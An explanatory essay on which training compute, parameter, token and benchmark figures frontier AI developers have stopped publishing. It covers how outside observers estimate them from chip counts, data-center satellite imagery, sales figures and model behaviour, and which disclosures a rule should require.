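# Which frontier AI developer disclosures outside observers need to track capability trends

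## What outside observers track and what developers stopped publishing

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside observers follow their progress by tracking the size of the models, the amount of data and computing used to train them, and their scores on standard tests. Until about 2022, the developers published most of these numbers. The leading ones now publish almost nothing about size, data or computing, though they still publish test scores.

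### Who follows the trends, and what for

Much of this outside work starts with data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021. Its database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems dating back to 1950 and lists their compute, size, data, cost and hardware. *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), takes its counts and charts of notable models from that database. The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions each year and later grades them, as in *The State of AI Report 2026* (2026).

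Several kinds of decisions depend on these trend lines. A company choosing between a downloadable model and a closed one it has to rent needs to know how far the first lags behind the second. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on a line fitted to data from METR, an evaluator that measures how long a task AI models can complete. A regulator whose law applies above a set amount of computing needs to know how many models will exceed it next year. An investor wants to know whether a developer's spending is still producing progress. A government considering controls on chip exports wants to know how far one country's developers trail another's, and missing figures already make that harder to judge. Stanford HAI finds that US models use more computing than Chinese ones, but adds that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated"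 because US developers have not reported their training compute.

### What the numbers mean

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Training data is split into small pieces called tokens, which for text are words or parts of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model, and each step is one FLOP. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. A capability trend is a series of scores on comparable benchmarks over time.

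GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens using 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so anyone who has two of these figures can work out the third, but anyone who has only one must use indirect methods to estimate the others.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI put GPT-3's parameter count in the abstract of the paper introducing it, and for a while its competitors were just as open. An appendix to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists parameters, tokens and training FLOP for GPT-3 and three model families from Google and DeepMind (LaMDA, Gopher and Chinchilla), including the small test versions. It also reports that Google's PaLM has 540 billion parameters and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

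Readers could see from that table that DeepMind used about the same compute to train Gopher and Chinchilla, 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion, compared with Gopher's 280 billion) but was trained on about four times as much data (1.34 trillion tokens, compared with 325 billion).

This openness ended at OpenAI in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and mentions public and licensed training data. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report still gives many test scores, including 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and a score around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar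 exam.

The same report contains a chart that shows exactly what outsiders lost. OpenAI had trained a series of much smaller models and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to the results. C is training compute, L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), and c is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The curve, drawn from models with far less compute, predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. So compute was a good guide to this measure of performance, and OpenAI had the evidence. But it scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1. A forecaster could see the shape of the relationship and had no way to place GPT-4, or the next model, on it in FLOP.

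OpenAI planned to share more technical detail with third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. But later public releases followed the GPT-4 report in withholding such detail. Stanford HAI reports that by 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers publish training code even less often; they released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without it.

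Withheld figures also distort the trends in the figures still published. Parameter counts have probably kept growing, although reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. The companies most likely to have built larger models have stopped reporting, so the flat trend mostly reflects other developers' models, and Stanford HAI itself thinks the figures understate the growth. Training compute has kept climbing over the same period, but that series depends on Epoch AI's estimates where developers don't disclose their figures. Forecasters have shifted toward things they can observe or infer without a developer's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists studies of chip shipments, data centers and company spending for the autumn of 2026, including a figure of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

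### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities have issued since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers build other products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators cover the inputs to a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. A company generally earns a point for disclosing a fact, regardless of what the fact shows about its conduct.

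The team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports from public documents for six more, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. In a summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team names four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effect on society. For someone tracking capabilities the first two matter most, and on those the leading developers score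 well below an already low average. These are the percentages of available points that Wan and colleagues awarded:

| Subject (indicators) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI | DeepSeek | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties, such as size (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 15% |
| Compute (9) | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% | 44% | 26% |
| Model information, such as parameters (4) | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 38% |
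| Capabilities (4) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Release (8) | 75% | 88% | 63% | 50% | 63% | 69% |

A compute score of 11% means one point out of nine. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. DeepSeek scores better partly because anyone can download its models and see their size. Downloading a model reveals much less about how the company made it, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with its full data recipe.

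The capabilities row needs some explanation, since test scores are the one thing developers still publish freely. Twelve of the 13 companies released them. Only AI21 Labs and IBM also released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without being more capable. OpenAI disclosed more about this overlap in 2023, when its GPT-4 report described checks for it. OpenAI excluded one benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding parts of it in the training data. The co-chairs of the AI Index, introducing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), write that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report".

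Transparency very likely fell less between 2024 and 2025 than the 17-point drop in the average Foundation Model Transparency Index score implies. For the 2025 edition, the researchers kept 9 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones, and they deliberately made several stricter. Four companies also entered for the first time, with scores of 14, 14, 26 and 32, according to the Index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without them, the other nine average about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half the drop. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to file reports, which often contained previously unpublished facts, but only 30% agreed in 2025.

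Some of the decline is real, and individual cases are the better evidence for it. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but withheld it in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published the documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised questions. IBM and Writer, however, raised their scores under the stricter indicators.

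The figure of 40 also dates from December 2025 and describes the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Several generations of models and new legal reporting duties have appeared since. The Index also focuses on released models, while some of the most capable ones are now used inside the companies that built them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use such models to automate their own research, with little outside oversight. It proposes disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weighs the risks of each.

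### Why developers withhold the figures

Competition is the reason developers give most plainly for publishing less. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2023) that the company kept details of GPT-4 secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to replicate the model quickly. His secondary reason was safety. He said it would be important to limit what people knew about how to make models as they became capable of serious harm. In another interview that week, which Fortune (2023) quoted, he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

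Both arguments are strongest for technical methods. A rival that learns how a developer filtered its data or ran the later stages of training can copy the work, and so can a malicious group with enough computing power. A training compute total gives them much less to copy. It reveals roughly what the run cost, which competitors can already estimate to some degree.

Still, a summary figure can reveal a method. The clearest example is Gopher and Chinchilla, whose parameter and token counts showed competitors that DeepMind had decided to train smaller models on more data. A parameter count also gives some indication of what a model costs to run, and therefore of the developer's profit margin. Developers thus have a better case for withholding parameters and tokens than for withholding total compute, though competitors can learn something about how efficiently a company trains by comparing even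 total compute with a benchmark score.

Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. IBM, for instance, published a breakdown of the $10 million it spent on its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million on data processing and $2 million each on preliminary searches for good settings, the final pre-training run and the later training stages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because IBM and Writer sell to businesses that value documentation, and their models are not the ones rivals most want to copy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum industry body that the Index scored, all landed in the middle of the ranking. Shared commercial pressure would explain that at least as well as five separate choices would.

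A court has considered one version of the competition argument. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that requires summaries of training data, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In March 2026, the judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" in the order (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI had not shown that a high-level summary would destroy a trade secret, but the ruling leaves open whether one could. The litigation ahead includes an appeal, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

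The risk of misuse is a poor reason to withhold a FLOP total, which helps nobody build a weapon. It is a better reason to be careful with detailed results from tests of dangerous abilities, particularly for a model that outsiders cannot yet try. Similarly, security is a reason to withhold the layout of a company's defenses, which could help a thief, but not the number of tokens in a training run. Even so, eight of the 13 companies in the Index described how they protect their models against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

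Developers also publish less because documentation takes work, and they now update their models so often that it falls behind. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI regulation, called this "documentation drift" after comparing seven models on 21 measures, according to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*. A full technical report does take substantial work, but publishing a single total that the developer needs for its own budgeting takes little.

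Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits over training data, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, also discourage companies from describing their data at all. A list of sources could give a plaintiff evidence. But observers can track the growth of training data with only a token count, which would be of little use to a plaintiff because it doesn't identify any particular book or website.

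## Estimating undisclosed compute and model size from outside

Stanford HAI treats training compute as a number that outsiders can estimate without the developers' help. If a model's size and amount of training data are public, they can calculate its compute almost exactly with one multiplication. For closed frontier models, they have to guess the hardware, the length of the run and its efficiency, and can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. They can count the world's AI chips more accurately and work out fairly well which companies use them, but it is much harder to find out what each company does with its chips.

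### From parameters and tokens

As a formula for training compute, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute is approximately 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats if the developer goes through the data more than once. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, within 1% of OpenAI's own total.

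Many newer models are sparse: they contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. For a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion would give 9 × 10²⁵, which is 20 times too high. A leaked total parameter count is therefore of little use for estimating compute without the active count.

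Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's model database, requires staff to use this formula whenever they have enough information, because the alternative usually involves guessing how efficiently the chips ran. They rarely have enough information to use it for the leading closed models.

### From chips and days

The alternative is to multiply out the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

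Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50%.

Developers sometimes publish almost all the inputs to this formula. OpenAI wrote that training its largest ImageGPT model took roughly 2,500 days of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip, or 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 30% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP per second.

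For a current frontier model, an outsider might have only a rumor about the size of the cluster. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) at 35% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, like Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers:

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With 25% utilization and 60 days, the total falls to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 45% and 120 days, it rises to 4.6 × 10²⁶. All of these values are reasonable, so even an outsider who knows the exact number and type of chips can only narrow the total to a 3.6-fold range. If a law applied above 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, the outsider couldn't tell whether it covered this model.

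The real uncertainty is larger, because the other inputs can also be wrong. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use them. At the same utilization, using 8-bit numbers would double the middle estimate to 5.4 × 10²⁶ and raise the top of the range to 9.2 × 10²⁶. Runs could also last longer than 120 days. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and argues that runs stop being worthwhile at around nine months.

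The size of a developer's cluster is an unreliable guide to how many chips a training run used. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models there. Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000 H100s. An outsider who assumed that Meta had used the whole cluster would have overestimated the run's compute threefold.

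Epoch AI gives the figures in its database one of three labels, each representing a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate can be "confident" even if Epoch AI had to guess the utilization. GPT-4 is "speculative" because Epoch AI worked out the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. The label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so the compute figure alone may be more precise. The top of a speculative range is almost 1,000 times the bottom. Errors this large matter little for a trend that spans decades and many orders of magnitude, but they make it nearly impossible to tell which of two rival flagship models took more compute to train.

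### From the model's behavior

Anyone with access to a model can test it, and the results give some evidence of how much compute the developer used to train it. When Epoch AI has no hardware details for a closed model, it can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, and describes the estimate as low-precision.

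This method assumes that the developer was about as efficient as its competitors. If Anthropic had found a better way to train Claude, the method would have overestimated Claude's training compute. Such estimates are therefore useless for studying how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from such analyses.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how well it answers questions about obscure facts. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum by reasoning, so it must have stored the year. Earlier experiments suggest that models store between two and four bits of such knowledge per parameter. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some of the hardest require naming a little-cited computer scientist's field and one real paper, project, affiliation or co-author.

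Li calibrated the test on 93 downloadable models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. When Li predicted each model's size using a calibration on the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. For a new model, the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimated size to three times it. On ordinary benchmarks, newer models score much higher than older ones of the same size, but Li found almost no such improvement on obscure facts, so the calibration should go out of date slowly.

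Li's size estimate is least reliable for closed models, the ones outsiders most want to measure. Several of them may be larger than any downloadable model, which would leave no model of known size to compare them with. Some also refuse questions they could answer, which makes them look smaller than they are. For sparse models, the score follows total parameters more closely than active ones, so the estimate can't be used directly in the 6 × N × D formula for training compute, where N is the number of active parameters.

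Prices and output speed are better evidence of the number of active parameters. A model with more active parameters costs more to run and generates text more slowly on the same hardware. But Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more, since outsiders don't know which chips the company uses, how many requests it processes together or how coarsely it rounds the parameters to save memory. The price also includes a profit margin. Still, estimates based on prices and estimates based on obscure facts err for different reasons, so an estimate supported by both deserves more trust than one supported by only one of them.

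Speed tests can also reveal differences in design. A September 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* measured how input length affects the delay before a model starts answering. The delay grew with the square of the input length for GPT-5.6 and almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5. This suggests that the two companies handle long inputs differently, but it doesn't show how large either model is.

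### From cooling fans, permits and chip sales

The computers that train frontier models are hard to hide because they use so much power. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment needs about 1,450 watts, so the hypothetical 100,000-chip run above would need about 145 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center database describes how the institute finds and measures such sites. Researchers start from news reports and company announcements, then check satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Computers turn nearly all their power into heat, so this gives an estimate of the power the site's computers use. Dividing that by the power needed per chip gives the number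 of chips.

Permits provide a check on estimates of cooling capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and their model estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The same approach failed at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The researchers estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size, and later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

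Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This may slightly overstate their accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned its cooling model on some of the same data it used for checking. Others would also struggle to reproduce the work. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI has published its method but not the details of how to interpret the satellite images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells a similar model to companies.

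Even so, a factor of 1.4 is far better than anything available for a single training run. Coverage is a bigger problem. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Small sites are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. A site's owner is also often public when its user isn't. Epoch AI's database page *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100 chips. It lists Google as the owner and marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative".

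Sales figures include chips at sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts with Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue, divides it among chip types using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides by estimated prices. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to check the result when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October, excluding China. Epoch AI's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million, respectively.

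The Hopper result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI already had Huang's figures when it settled on some of its Hopper prices. The estimated number of chips depends heavily on those prices. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's accounts puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI raised its price ranges for 2024 and 2025, partly because of the disclosure. It reports no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15% shortfall there is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. That error is still small for a figure that a company doesn't normally publish.

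There has been no comparable check for Google's own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI infers their number from the revenue of their supplier, Broadcom, and from estimates of the production cost per chip and Broadcom's profit margin. For the third quarter of 2026, it estimated roughly 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Across all the makers Epoch AI tracks, quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to its *Data Insights*.

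### Which developer has the chips

Observers can't infer much about any one developer's computing power from the world total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using only 10 to 15% of the AI computing power in operation, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as advertising systems and other companies' cloud customers. Counting the chips a developer owns doesn't work either, because most of the five rent their chips or share a parent company's.

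Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combines whatever evidence exists for each of them. These are its estimates for the end of 2025, in order of certainty:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | Company statements and SpaceX's share-offering filing |
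| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A leaked OpenAI memo about its competitor |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Google's total fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Meta's total fleet and a guess at the lab's share |

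The estimates are tightest where the companies disclosed most. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was the only one of the five to publish its capacity over time in gigawatts: 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and 1.9 GW for 2025. For Google and Meta, the estimates of total chips are decent, and the uncertainty is mostly about how each parent company divides them. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but that half includes some of DeepMind's work. Epoch AI admits to "significant guesswork" about DeepMind's share and calls its range for Meta's lab "vibe-sy".

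Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute by dividing its reported cloud spending by the rental price of a chip. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power figures. The two methods' estimates for the end of 2024 differed more, at 506,000 and 384,000, but were still within or nearly within each other's error ranges.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. In the leaked memo, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of its own. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 cloud spending at $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the gap, or OpenAI may have been wrong about Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic's later accounts roughly support the spending figure. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic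 $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025. To reach $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have needed to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which falls between its average of about $1.5 billion a quarter earlier that year and about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026.

### How much goes into training

The size of a developer's chip fleet sets only a very high upper limit on the compute in its training runs. If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100-equivalents for a single run of 90 days at 35% utilization, it would have reached 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 17 times the hypothetical run above. But OpenAI was also using those chips to serve about a billion users and run experiments, so no single run used the whole fleet.

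Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. OpenAI reportedly split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, so applying its ratio to Anthropic would probably give the wrong answer. Satellite images could not have shown Anthropic's split, because a chip draws power whether it is training a model or answering a question.

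Research compute, meaning all the compute a developer uses to develop models, goes mostly to small-scale experiments, data generation and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The spending figures for the two Chinese companies are reliable because they come from share-offering documents, but the training costs are outside estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%.

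These shares make a large difference to any estimate that starts from a chip fleet. Halving OpenAI's ceiling of 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP to exclude serving users, then multiplying by 9.6%, gives about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all the final runs in those 90 days. Using MiniMax's 22.6% instead would give 5.3 × 10²⁶. Both estimates are rough because the shares measure spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

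The split between final training runs and experiments also changes over time, so compute for final runs can fall while total development compute rises. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and projections at the time put the 2025 figure at $9 billion (later reports suggest about $8 billion). Someone who tracked only final runs would have concluded that OpenAI was scaling down in a year when its spending on research compute grew by more than half.

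### Training that the formulas leave out

The 6 × N × D formula suits pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model generates much of its own training material during this stage, so observers can't infer the number of tokens involved from the size of the original dataset. Generating a token uses about two FLOP per active parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt without training on it.

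An estimate based on the number of chips and days of training would include all this compute, but it needs the right utilization rate, which is lower when a model spends most of its time generating text, as in reinforcement learning. Outside observers don't seem to know how much lower. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1 to 10% in its appendix, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training.

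Synthetic data, which is training data written by other models, raises a similar problem. If a model with 10N active parameters wrote all D tokens used to train a model with N active parameters, generating the data would take 2 × 10N × D = 20ND operations, more than three times the 6ND needed to train on it. Denain and Wu count data generation as research compute and leave it out of the final run. That is sensible, but it lets a developer lower its "training compute" by shifting work to data generation, without using less compute overall.

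Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model gains some abilities that were developed with someone else's compute. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. If this is true, an outsider who estimated MiniMax's compute from its benchmark scores would get too high a figure, because some of the compute behind those scores was Anthropic's.

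When the stronger model belongs to the same developer and stays unreleased, outsiders may not know it exists. Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, and outsiders know about the training run only because Meta described it. Without that description, observers would still have seen the 100,000-chip cluster, but they could have attributed its activity to experiments or to the smaller Llama 4 models.

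## Choosing which inputs and test results to ask for

A disclosure rule can't ask for everything, because each extra item gives developers another reason to fight it. Five questions help to rank the candidates:

- How far would the figure move a forecast?
- Can outsiders already estimate it well enough?
- What would it reveal to rivals?
- How easily could a developer game it?
- Will it still mean the same thing in two years?

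Test results rank highest on these questions, provided the developer also states how it ran the tests. Computing totals come next. Parameter counts rank near the bottom, although they were the first figure people noticed developers had stopped publishing.

Many interesting figures would not change a forecast, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), describes one that did. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. That result led her to conclude by early March, with ten months of the year left, that her forecast was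 "much too conservative".

Rivals often want the same evidence as forecasters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It makes sense to ask for totals and conclusions first, since developers have a weaker case for withholding those than for withholding the working behind them.

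### What a precise figure is worth

When a quantity grows steadily, an error in its size is equivalent to an error in time. If it grows g-fold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of k is wrong by

ln k ÷ ln g years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold error in a compute estimate corresponds to ln 3 ÷ ln 5 = 0.68 years of growth, or about eight months. (Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth rate, 4× to 6×, gives seven to ten months.) A tenfold error corresponds to 17 months, and a 31-fold error, which the "speculative" label on GPT-4's compute allows for, to more than two years.

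Eight months is longer than the 4.4-month lag Mozilla found between downloadable and closed models. So an outsider often can't tell which of two developers is ahead in compute, because estimates for closed models are accurate to about a factor of three at best.

A threefold error today shifts every later date on the trend line by the same eight months. That matters little for a 2040 forecast but a lot for a regulator who wants to know how many models will cross a threshold next year.

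Developers could provide most of this value without disclosing exact figures. For example, a rule could let them report training compute in bands that double, such as 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 4 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An observer who used the geometric midpoint of the band would be off by at most a factor of 1.4, which is less than three months of growth at the trend rate. The bands would be too coarse for rivals to compare training efficiency to within 20%.

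### Parameters, tokens and data sources

Parameter counts are weak evidence on nearly every question. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters, so size was a poor guide to capability even when developers published it. Sparse models have made it a worse guide, because a developer can truthfully report either the total number of parameters or the much smaller number that are active. Outsiders can already estimate the total to within a factor of about three by testing a model on obscure facts, at least for models no larger than the largest downloadable ones. The active count would be more useful to them, but disclosing it would also let rivals estimate roughly what the model costs to run.

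A token count would give outsiders new information, since they have no good way to estimate it for a closed model. But its meaning is getting vaguer. Developers might count a text once or every time training passes over it, and they might include or leave out text written by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes much of its own training material. Two honest companies could easily report figures several times apart for similar training runs.

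A list of training data sources would hardly change a capability forecast, though it may be useful to copyright holders. It would help much more to know whether the data included the test questions. About 15% of the tasks in METR's main suite are public. When METR (2026) dropped those tasks, most models' results changed by 5 to 10%, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic could have trained on the public tasks, but when METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't. METR thinks the gap came from a handful of optimization tasks, a type of work at which this model is unusually good. That seems likely, but nobody outside Anthropic could have ruled out training on the public tasks. A rule should require developers to say, with every test score, whether the training data included the test questions.

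### Training compute, research compute and efficiency

Training compute is a much better input to ask for, because outsiders' estimates of it have large errors and the total gives rivals little to copy. The gap in public knowledge is also growing. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, although METR had published a result for that model a year earlier. At 5× growth a year, the largest run should have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Either the trend had slowed sharply or somebody had trained a much larger model whose compute outsiders couldn't measure, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

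Asking for compute by stage (pre-training, reinforcement learning and the generation of training data) would mostly stop developers from shrinking the reported total by moving work into data generation. But the share that a leading developer devotes to reinforcement learning, like Chinchilla's token count, would show competitors which direction to take. Reporting the split in bands would reduce this problem too, though less, because even a rough split shows the direction.

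Research compute covers every kind of development, so a developer can't lower the reported figure by relabeling one kind as another. The only boundary open to dispute is between research and serving customers. The figure should also keep its meaning as training methods change. However, outsiders have less need for this disclosure, because they can already estimate chip fleets to within a factor of two or three, and some companies' research spending is public.

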